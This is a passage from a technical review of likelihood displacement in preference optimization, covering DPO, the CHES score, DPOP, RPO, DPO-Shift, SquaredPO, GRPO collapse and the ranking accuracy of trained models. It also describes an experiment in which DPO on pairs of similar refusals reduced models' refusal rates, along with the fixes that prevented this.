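Several explanations appeared in 2024. *Smaug* (Pal et al.) attributed the fall to pairs whose responses are nearly identical, and showed in controlled settings that a small edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) can cause it. This is plausible because the loss depends on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. If two solutions to a mathematics problem share their first twenty tokens, those tokens contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel, so the loss does nothing to keep them likely.

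In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the part of an update that lowers a response's likelihood, which they call the negative gradient. According to Razin and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues attributed displacement to similar pairs, training on many samples, and limited model capacity. A model too small to raise the likelihood of every chosen response and lower that of every rejected one would fail to do so for some of them. But in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, methods with a negative gradient or fresh samples from the policy generally beat methods that only raise the likelihood of good responses, especially when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model.

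Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argued that the fall is what one should expect. Their argument starts from an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\theta)$$

The left side is the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model. The right side is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model, so any change from the reference model lowers this average. In the three-response example from the first section, the average log-probability of these responses is 0.25 lower even under the perfectly trained policy.

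The argument so far covers the reference model's responses as a whole. It should also apply to the chosen responses when developers fine-tune on them before DPO, as they often do, because this SFT step makes the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model. Their average implicit reward should then fall too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues checked this with Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. With SFT first, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

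The identity is exact, but the conclusion depends heavily on the SFT step. If the reference model in the three-response example generates both responses in every pair and Bradley–Terry judges pick the winner, the chosen responses have an average log-ratio of almost exactly zero at the optimum, instead of −0.25. The identity also can't be used to predict the size of the fall, which is the forward KL and isn't controlled by DPO, or to identify which responses gain probability.

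### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by removing nearly everything that could cause displacement. Their prompts ask a model whether it would make a certain statement, a question it can answer with one token. After one epoch of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens, at $\beta = 0.1$. For each model and token pair, they did ten runs with different prompts and discarded any in which the loss rose at any point, leaving five to ten runs. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the remaining runs.

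| Model | Chosen over rejected | DPO after SFT | DPO without SFT | IPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

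In the standard setup, the probability of the preferred response fell by 0.21 to 0.96. Displacement therefore does not require multiple samples or multi-token responses. It does not require limited capacity either, since a model with 8 billion parameters can surely represent one preference between two tokens. All of these factors could still make displacement worse.

The probability sometimes went to tokens with the opposite meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40 in the first five steps. But by step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90 instead, and after 100 steps that token and its capitalized form had together gained 0.84. Under IPO, "Yes" gained 0.50 by step 25 before "no" overtook it again.

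The chosen token's probability also often recovered, or had risen steeply before it fell. The table shows the largest drop between any two training steps, not the change from start to finish. Over all 100 steps of DPO after SFT, the chosen token's probability rose on average in at least four of the six settings: by 0.18 for OLMo's "Yes", 0.71 and 0.84 for Gemma's "Yes" and "No", and 0.86 for Llama's "Sure". These four would not count as displacement if the paper's definition were applied to the whole run.

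This matters most for the SFT explanation. Without SFT, the chosen token's probability still fell from its peak, but it finished above its starting point in all or most runs of every setting. That agrees with what Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw in Pythia. The one-token runs show that the probability can fall steeply during training without SFT, but not that it can fall below its starting point. A later experiment by Razin and colleagues on refusing unsafe requests provides better evidence for that. Chosen responses became less likely overall, even though the researchers had not first fine-tuned the models on them.

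### How widening the gap can lower both probabilities

To predict the next token, a language model first converts the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector $W_z$, its unembedding. The token's score is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

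For one-token responses, that total cancels from the gap:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}) \cdot h$$

The most direct way to widen the gap by changing $h$ is to move $h$ along $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. This changes the score of every token $z$ in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$, so the score rises for any token where this product is positive. If such tokens gain more than the chosen token $y_w$, probability shifts from $y_w$ to them.

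A vocabulary of three tokens with one-dimensional vectors is enough to show this. Take the starting probabilities as given, hold the token vectors fixed, and train the model to prefer "No" over "Never". The difference between their vectors is −1 − (−2) = 1, so training increases $h$. Moving it by one unit gives:

| Token | Vector | Starting probability | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
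| No | −1 | 0.85 | −1 | 0.295 |
| Never | −2 | 0.05 | −2 | 0.006 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.10 | +2 | 0.698 |

The model was 17 times as likely to answer "No" as "Never", and is now 46 times as likely. With $\beta = 1$ and the starting model as reference, this change reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.313. But the most likely answer is now "Yes". "Never" lies further in the negative direction than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it toward "Yes".

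The effect is subtler with real token vectors, which have thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" partly cancels what the two words share, such as negation, and the remainder may have little to do with the meaning of "No". Razin and colleagues split the difference vector into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger in all six settings. For Gemma, with "No" preferred over "Never", the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part had length 0.16.

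Their theorem for a single pair of one-token responses identifies two quantities that push the chosen token down:

$$W_{y_w} \cdot W_{y_l} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{z \neq y_w,\, y_l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\; W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

The first is large when the two responses have similar vectors, and the second is large when tokens to which the model already assigns high probability have vectors that point along the difference between the two response vectors.

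Training also updates the token vectors, which raises the probability of the chosen token. In the example, the initial rate of change in the log-probability of "No" is proportional to $-0.25 + 0.2\,\|h\|^2$, where the first term comes from moving $h$ and the second from moving the vectors. The probability of "No" therefore initially falls only if $\|h\|$ is less than about 1.12.

This upward push counts against another explanation. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, described a squeezing effect, in which pushing down a rejected token moves most of the probability it loses to tokens that are already likely. They suggested that this causes displacement, but they analyzed a model with a fixed hidden embedding $h$. Razin and colleagues proved that when $h$ is fixed and the model trains on a single pair of one-token responses, the chosen token never loses probability,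 because the direct push on it always outweighs the squeezing. At least in that setting, displacement requires $h$ to change.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

A longer response has a hidden embedding at each position, and all positions share the same token vectors. An update that makes a token less likely after one prefix therefore also affects that token after other prefixes, in proportion to the inner product of the two prefixes' hidden embeddings. As a result, the rate of change of the chosen response's log-probability includes inner products between the embeddings at every chosen position and every rejected position, and between those at the chosen response's own positions.

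Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that more than 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and replaced them all with one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big(\sum_{k} h^w_k\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_{k'} h^l_{k'}\Big) - \Big\|\sum_{k} h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

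Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$th token of the chosen response, and $h^l_{k'}$ is the corresponding embedding for the $k'$th token of the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. If the chosen response's embeddings sum to (3, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3 for a rejected response whose embeddings sum to (4, 1), and 1 − 10 = −9 for one whose embeddings sum to (1, −2).

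To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They trained a model on each subset for one epoch and recorded the change in the chosen responses' average log-probability. On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets matched the size of the fall perfectly for every model. Training on high-scoring subsets caused severe displacement, while training on low-scoring ones made the chosen responses more likely. They repeated the test with rankings by edit distance and by the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings, but neither ranking predicted displacement. The chosen responses became more likely in almost all of those subsets, and the few falls were minor.

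Pal and colleagues were thus right that pairs of similar responses can cause displacement, but similar wording is a poor predictor of which pairs will. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still links displacement to pairs whose responses the model represents internally as similar.

The CHES score is sensitive to length, which weakens the test. Inner products between hidden embeddings are nearly always positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. In high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, and in low-scoring pairs it was often shorter. The comparison did not include a ranking by length difference, so it is unclear how much of the score's success comes from length alone.

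The theory behind the score also simplifies a great deal. It treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter, whereas in a real network they all depend on shared weights. It assumes infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent, while the experiments used the RMSProp optimizer. It also describes the direction of change at only one moment in training, which matters because the one-token runs often reversed direction. For long responses, it gives no practical way to identify which responses gain probability. These may be good paraphrases of the chosen response, or they may be harmful.

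### How updates spread between pairs

The theory so far covers one pair at a time, but real datasets contain thousands. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for how one gradient step changes a response's probability. The step raises the probability if the response wins more of its comparisons in the data than the model predicts, and lowers it if the response wins fewer. A chosen response that appears in only one pair has won its only comparison, and the model always predicts a win rate below 100%, so each step should raise the response's probability.

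When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair for one step, the probability of the chosen response rose and that of the rejected one fell, as the rule predicts. Most other responses barely changed in probability, but one with a similar meaning to the chosen response also rose noticeably. When they took one step on many pairs, many of the chosen responses became less probable. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to updates on one response affecting others with related meanings, an effect the rule has no term for.

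Their single-pair result covers only the first step, so it need not contradict the one-token experiments. In five of Razin and colleagues' six settings, the chosen token was among the three whose probability had risen most after five steps of DPO following SFT, in all or most runs. The large falls in its probability generally came later.

Razin and colleagues worked out the effect of other pairs for one-token responses. A second pair, $(\tilde y_w, \tilde y_l)$ on prompt $\tilde x$, contributes to the chosen token's rate of change on prompt $x$ in proportion to $h_x \cdot h_{\tilde x}$ times

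$$\mathbb{1}[y_w = \tilde y_w] - \mathbb{1}[y_w = \tilde y_l] + \pi_\theta(\tilde y_l \mid x) - \pi_\theta(\tilde y_w \mid x)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The inner products between prompts were almost always positive, so the sign of this expression usually decides the direction. It is negative when the pairs contradict each other, with one pair's chosen token being the other's rejected token. But it can also be negative when they don't. Suppose that the chosen token on one prompt is "Sure", and another pair prefers "Yes" over "No". If the model considers "Yes" likelier than "No" on the first prompt as well, training on the second pair raises "Yes" there and pushes "Sure" down. This gives some support to the suggestion that many samples make displacement worse, even though a single sample is enough to cause it.

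### An explanation based on the optimum

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the penalties from which the DPO loss can be derived, rather than in how training proceeds. The usual derivation starts from a KL penalty that covers every possible response, but they show that the same loss follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset.

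With this narrower penalty, a policy can move probability to responses outside the dataset at no cost, so it favors the one with the highest reward, $r_{\max}$. Setting derivatives to zero then gives, for each response in the dataset,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = e^{-1 + (r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

The terms $-1$ and $r_{\max}$ are the same for both responses in a pair, so they cancel from the gap, just as the partition function does in the original derivation. When the dataset has only two responses per prompt, some response outside it probably has at least as high a reward as those inside. If so, every response in the dataset falls to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. A chosen response that started at 0.3 would end at about 0.11 or lower.

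The result confirms that a policy that keeps its probability on the chosen responses and one that moves it elsewhere minimize the loss equally well. It doesn't show that training will lead to the second policy, because Pipano and colleagues do not model the path that training takes. If some other token, such as "No" with a leading space, was just as good an answer, this account implies that Gemma's "No" should have lost at least 63% of its starting probability in the one-token runs. It gained 0.84 instead.

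## When does a falling probability of preferred responses do harm, and what prevents it?

When a chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it, and the harm depends on which ones. Razin and colleagues call this shift, or displacement, *benign* if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. Both kinds occurred in their one-token runs. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the notable gains were in other spellings of "yes". When it was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never" also rose.

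Displacement is probably often harmless in ordinary chat training, since DPO has improved many models' scores on general benchmarks. A request for advice has many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily shift to another. Displacement is riskier in mathematics, because most changes to a correct solution make it wrong. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) both reported that plain DPO did worse on mathematics than a version with an extra term to keep correct solutions likely.

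### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues chose refusals for their main test of harm because it is easy to tell whether a model has refused. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better than non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own responses to 85% of the prompts.

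Training made both models refuse less. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drops, because the training aimed only to make the models refuse.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Such a pair only ranks one refusal above another, with no information about whether to refuse. Lowering the probability of the worse refusal can also lower that of the better one, as with "Never" and "No". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on all the data. Training only on pairs of non-refusals did too, but that result is less informative, because training on compliant answers could encourage compliance even without displacement.

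Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (the embedding-based measure of similarity, here adjusted for length). Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the rate fall again. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so much of the benefit may come from removing pairs that don't distinguish refusing from complying. DPO on a separate set of human-labeled responses from many different models caused no displacement.

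### Holding up the chosen response

Filtering discards most of the data, so most other fixes change the loss instead. DPO-Positive (DPOP), from Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

DPOP's penalty is zero unless the chosen response is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. In the example from the first section, the chosen response falls from 0.3 to 0.03 and the rejected one from 0.2 to 0.002, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.095 at $\beta = 1$. The DPOP loss stays at 0.693 with $\lambda = 1$ and rises to 2.398 with $\lambda = 2$.

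Regularized preference optimization (RPO), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds an SFT term outside the DPO loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* uses a version that averages over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response. For one-token responses and $\lambda = 1$, the total loss in the example rises from 1.897 to 3.602. Unlike DPOP's penalty, the SFT term always pushes the chosen response up, even after DPO has separated the pair and its own gradient has nearly vanished.

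### Weakening the push on the rejected response

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - f\, \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

With $f = 0.5$, a hundredfold fall in the rejected response's probability only offsets a tenfold fall in the chosen one's, so the loss in the example stays at 0.693. With $f = 0.95$, the loss drops to 0.119, close to DPO's 0.095.

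Over a single training step, the method's effect on the chosen response depends on the inner product of the two responses' log-probability gradients. If it is positive, pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one, and a smaller $f$ helps. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. However, a smaller $f$ also reduces the reward margin, which the theory predicted for 81.7% of pairs. With a larger value, $f = 1.05$, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

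*ACPO*, the study of image-and-text models, adjusts the factor during training. It sets a target margin of $\delta$ per token, and computes

$$\alpha = \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}$$

The loss is DPO-Shift's with $\alpha$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, in place of $f$. The optimizer treats $\alpha$ as a constant. With $\delta = 0.1$ and two 100-token responses, the target is 20. If the chosen reward is 10 and the rejected reward is −20, $\alpha$ is 0.5, which halves the push on the rejected response. Before the margin reaches the target, $\alpha$ is 1 and the loss is the same as DPO's. (The experiments used a slightly narrower range, from 0.3 to 0.95.)

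On POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in an image, DPO lowered the score of the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 from 88.48 to 86.89, while ACPO raised it to 89.22. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. On MMBench, a general test, ACPO and DPO trained on the same data both scored 0.830, so the benefit depends on the task. The training data are proprietary, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

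In the POPE study, DPO lowered the score even though the chosen responses stayed more likely than before training, so harm occurred without displacement in the strict sense.

### Changing the divergence

Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a more general one:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

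Here $f$ is a function, not DPO-Shift's factor, and $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence. The 37% ceiling in Pipano and colleagues' account of displacement arises because that function is lowest at $t = 1/e$. More generally, under the same assumptions, an $f$ that is lowest at some $c \le 1$ limits the probabilities of the dataset's responses to $c$ times their reference values. Avoiding a forced fall therefore requires an $f$ whose lowest point is at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

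Their method, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. In the loss, each log-ratio is divided by the probability ratio itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\, \frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \beta\, \frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right), \qquad t_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \quad t_l = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the best response outside the dataset scores one point higher than the chosen one and $\beta = 1$, the chosen response ends at 57% of its reference probability, compared with 14% under the KL version. But the loss doesn't penalize a joint fall. In the running example, the loss drops almost to zero, lower than DPO's.

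SquaredPO probably helps mainly by leveling off much sooner than DPO. If $\beta = 0.01$, as in the experiments, and the chosen response keeps its reference probability, SquaredPO's loss on a pair reaches 0.01 when the rejected response falls to about 1% of its reference probability. For DPO's loss to reach 0.01, the rejected response's probability must fall by a factor of about $10^{200}$.

The experiments fit this reading. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's.

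| Epochs of training | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO thus avoided the damage from overtraining, but it never did much better than the original model. After one epoch, before DPO had done any damage, the two methods scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.6% for DPO and 29.2% for SquaredPO) and MT-Bench (7.925 and 7.924).

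### Does less displacement make a better model?

*DPO-Shift* offers a direct test, because lowering $f$ steadily raises the probability of the chosen responses. These are some of its scores on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a stronger model grades from 1 to 10:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.75$ | 6.444 | 6.700 |
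| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| DPO | 6.513 | 6.875 |

The setting with the most probable chosen responses, $f = 0.5$, was clearly worse than DPO for both models. Some settings closer to 1 beat DPO on Llama, but no fixed setting did on Qwen. At $f = 0.95$, the average probability per token of the chosen test responses was about four times as high as after DPO (perplexity 4.5 versus 19.0), yet neither model's MT-Bench score was better than DPO's. DPO-Shift with $f$ near 1 did beat DPO in a separate comparison, but there the judge also saw the reference answer and rewarded closeness to it, which favors a method that makes such answers more likely.

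*The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, from November 2026, shows that a model can lose abilities even when its chosen responses hold steady. It trained Qwen3.5-4B with the RPO loss on preferences about financial filings, in eight runs. At every checkpoint, the average log-probability of a chosen token was within 0.08 of its starting value, while that of a rejected token eventually fell by 14.2. The study then tested three tasks:

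| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in log-probability of correct answers, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The preference data contained no examples of the sorting task. The SFT term kept the chosen responses likely, but nothing in the loss did the same for correct answers to other prompts. At one stage, nearly 20% of the sorting outputs were not valid labels, and many were made up, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Invalid labels later became less common, but the share of valid but wrong labels kept growing. Because every run included the SFT term, its effect on the damage is unknown. The drop in log-probability is also a poor guide to the size of the damage. It was 1.4 times as large for sorting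 as for tool calls, but the loss of accuracy was more than eight times as large.

These results are evidence against using the chosen responses' probability as a measure of success. A steep fall is a reason to check which other responses have become more likely, particularly when a model trains on pairs of similar refusals. But preventing the fall guarantees little about the rest of the model's behavior.

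### Wrong answers that resemble right ones

GRPO has no preference pairs, but it also pushes the probability of some responses up and others down. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and a share $p$ of the sampled answers is correct, each correct answer gets a training signal of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If six of eight answers are correct, these are 0.58 and −1.73, so GRPO pushes each wrong answer down three times as hard as it pushes each correct one up. It also penalizes any correct reasoning steps in a wrong answer.

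Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested what this does to the correct answers. For each mathematics question, they reset the model, applied one GRPO update to eight sampled answers, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct ones. The log-probability barely rose on some questions, and it often fell for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. This term is broader than displacement in DPO, which requires the log-probability to fall. The wrong answers to the most affected questions were often nearly right. In one such answer, the model correctly listed the prime numbers below 30, then left out 29 when it counted the odd ones.

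Removing the penalty on wrong answers entirely raised the probability of correct answers more than ordinary GRPO did on most questions, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged only 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% under ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues therefore removed the penalty only from selected tokens. Their method, NTHR, uses hidden embeddings to estimate how much penalizing each token in a wrong answer would lower the probability of the correct answers, and exempts the tokens with the highest estimates. These tokens were often parts of correct reasoning steps.

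NTHR raised the average to 41.9% for this model, and from 33.9% to 36.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. However, this is weak evidence of better reasoning. Nearly all of the 3B model's gain came from two small competition sets, where one more correct answer adds 2.5 or 3.3 points, and its scores on two other benchmarks fell.

The effect can be much more severe in models that use tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. Under plain GRPO, the reward of every model collapsed within 300 steps. In one run they examined closely, the probability of correct responses began to fall around step 60, while the reward was still rising, and dropped sharply after step 120 as the gradients exploded. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong responses retrieved the same documents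 as a correct response, yet GRPO still penalized those searches.

Their fix, LLDS, penalizes any fall in a token's probability since the previous policy:

$$\lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k)\big)$$

The penalty applies only to searches or answers whose total probability has fallen, and only in responses with at least the group's average reward. With $\lambda = 0.01$, training collapsed about 20 steps later than without the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.2$, training remained stable, and the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.480 on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.350 for the best GRPO checkpoint before collapse. PPO, which is more stable on this task, scored 0.431 without the penalty.

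Preventing the falls in probability with LLDS also prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that displacement contributes to it. But LLDS also limits how fast the policy can move away from its own successful responses, and that could stabilize training whatever caused the collapse.

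## Do trained models rank preferred responses above rejected ones?

In the available measurements, trained models do not reliably rank preferred responses above rejected ones. On common preference datasets, models trained with DPO or RLHF usually give the chosen response a higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This is barely better than the models they were trained from. DPO's loss explains much of this result. It rewards increasing the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model, so the loss can fall a long way before a wrongly ranked pair is ranked correctly. These measurements do not establish how much the ranking errors affect the text a model writes.

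### What the models score

Chen and colleagues tested fourteen open models, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models such as Mistral and Llama 2. Four had been through preference training: Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B with DPO, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT with RLHF. The other ten were pretrained or fine-tuned models of the kind that developers use as reference models. They sampled pairs from six preference datasets and counted how often each model gave the chosen response a probability at least as high as the rejected one's. Since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, they repeated the count with length-normalized probabilities, which average the log-probability over a response's tokens.

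On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, all fourteen models ranked the preferred response above the rejected one between 45.5% and 46.7% of the time, or between 49.5% and 52.9% with length normalization. Preference training made almost no difference. On the validation pairs of AlpacaFarm, Tulu 2 scored 41.9% without DPO and 42.1% with it, and Zephyr went from 41.5% to 42.1%. Llama 2's chat version scored 40.2%, below its base model (42.1%) and level with the 2019 model GPT-2.

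The exception was a dataset of synthetic pairs with responses from different models, on which most models exceeded 90% accuracy with length normalization. But Llama 2 scored 93.6% on these pairs before any preference training and 94.5% after it, so the pairs were easy to rank. Scores on UltraFeedback were much lower, at 1.2% to 3.5%, but there a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing would do 4.2% of the time.

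### How far this is from the ideal

A perfectly trained policy would not always rank pairs correctly either, because its odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by a correction that depends on the judges' preference and $\beta$. Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate an *idealized ranking accuracy*, the score that perfect optimization would reach. They needed the share of judges who preferred each response, so they used AlpacaFarm, which records four votes per pair. They didn't know the $\beta$ behind every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The ideal columns below give the median over those values.

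| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Length-normalized accuracy | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |

The shortfall, which they call the alignment gap, runs from 19 to 59 percentage points.

The size of the gap deserves some doubt. A smaller $\beta$ always means a larger correction, so the median is the result for the middle value, $\beta = 1$. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation treats a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1. At $\beta = 1$, a unanimous vote therefore corrects the reference model by 6.9 nats, and a three-to-one vote by only 1.1 (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability, or a factor of about 2.7). Log-probability gaps between whole responses are often much larger. In the reference model that Yang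 and colleagues examined, they had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats. Corrections of at most 6.9 nats seem too small to raise a model's ranking accuracy from about 42% to 99%.

The length-normalized ideals are also flawed because they apply the full correction to per-token averages, whereas DPO trains on total log-probabilities. For a 100-token response, adding 6.9 nats to the total would change the average by only 0.07 nats per token.

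A large gap probably still exists. DPO users typically choose a $\beta$ of 0.01 or 0.1, where a unanimous vote contributes about 690 or 69 nats, respectively, enough to outweigh most errors in the reference model. The comparison also mixes failure to learn with failure to generalize, because the formula describes a policy optimized on the test pairs, while AlpacaFarm's validation pairs were presumably new to these models. Separating the two requires examining the training pairs.

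### How the loss falls while the ranking stays wrong

Suppose the reference model favors the rejected response by $c$ nats, so that $c = \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big)$. DPO scores the policy on how much it has improved on this starting point. When the policy has closed the gap completely and gives both responses the same probability, the difference between their implicit rewards is $\beta c$. Chen and colleagues therefore proved that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

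$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $c = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.313 by the time the two responses tie. It therefore falls by more than half before the policy ranks the preferred response above the rejected one.

The loss also pushes less hard as it falls. The weight on a pair's gradient starts at 0.5, and at the tie it equals $\sigma(-\beta c)$:

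| Reference model's lead for the rejected response | Loss at the tie, $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight at the tie, $\beta = 0.1$ | Loss at the tie, $\beta = 0.01$ | Weight at the tie, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.644 | 0.475 | 0.688 | 0.498 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 100 nats | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.313 | 0.269 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair whose preferred response starts 50 nats below the rejected one in log-probability almost stops contributing to training before its ranking changes. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this *premature satisfaction* in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the effect, but the policy still has to close the same 50-nat gap.

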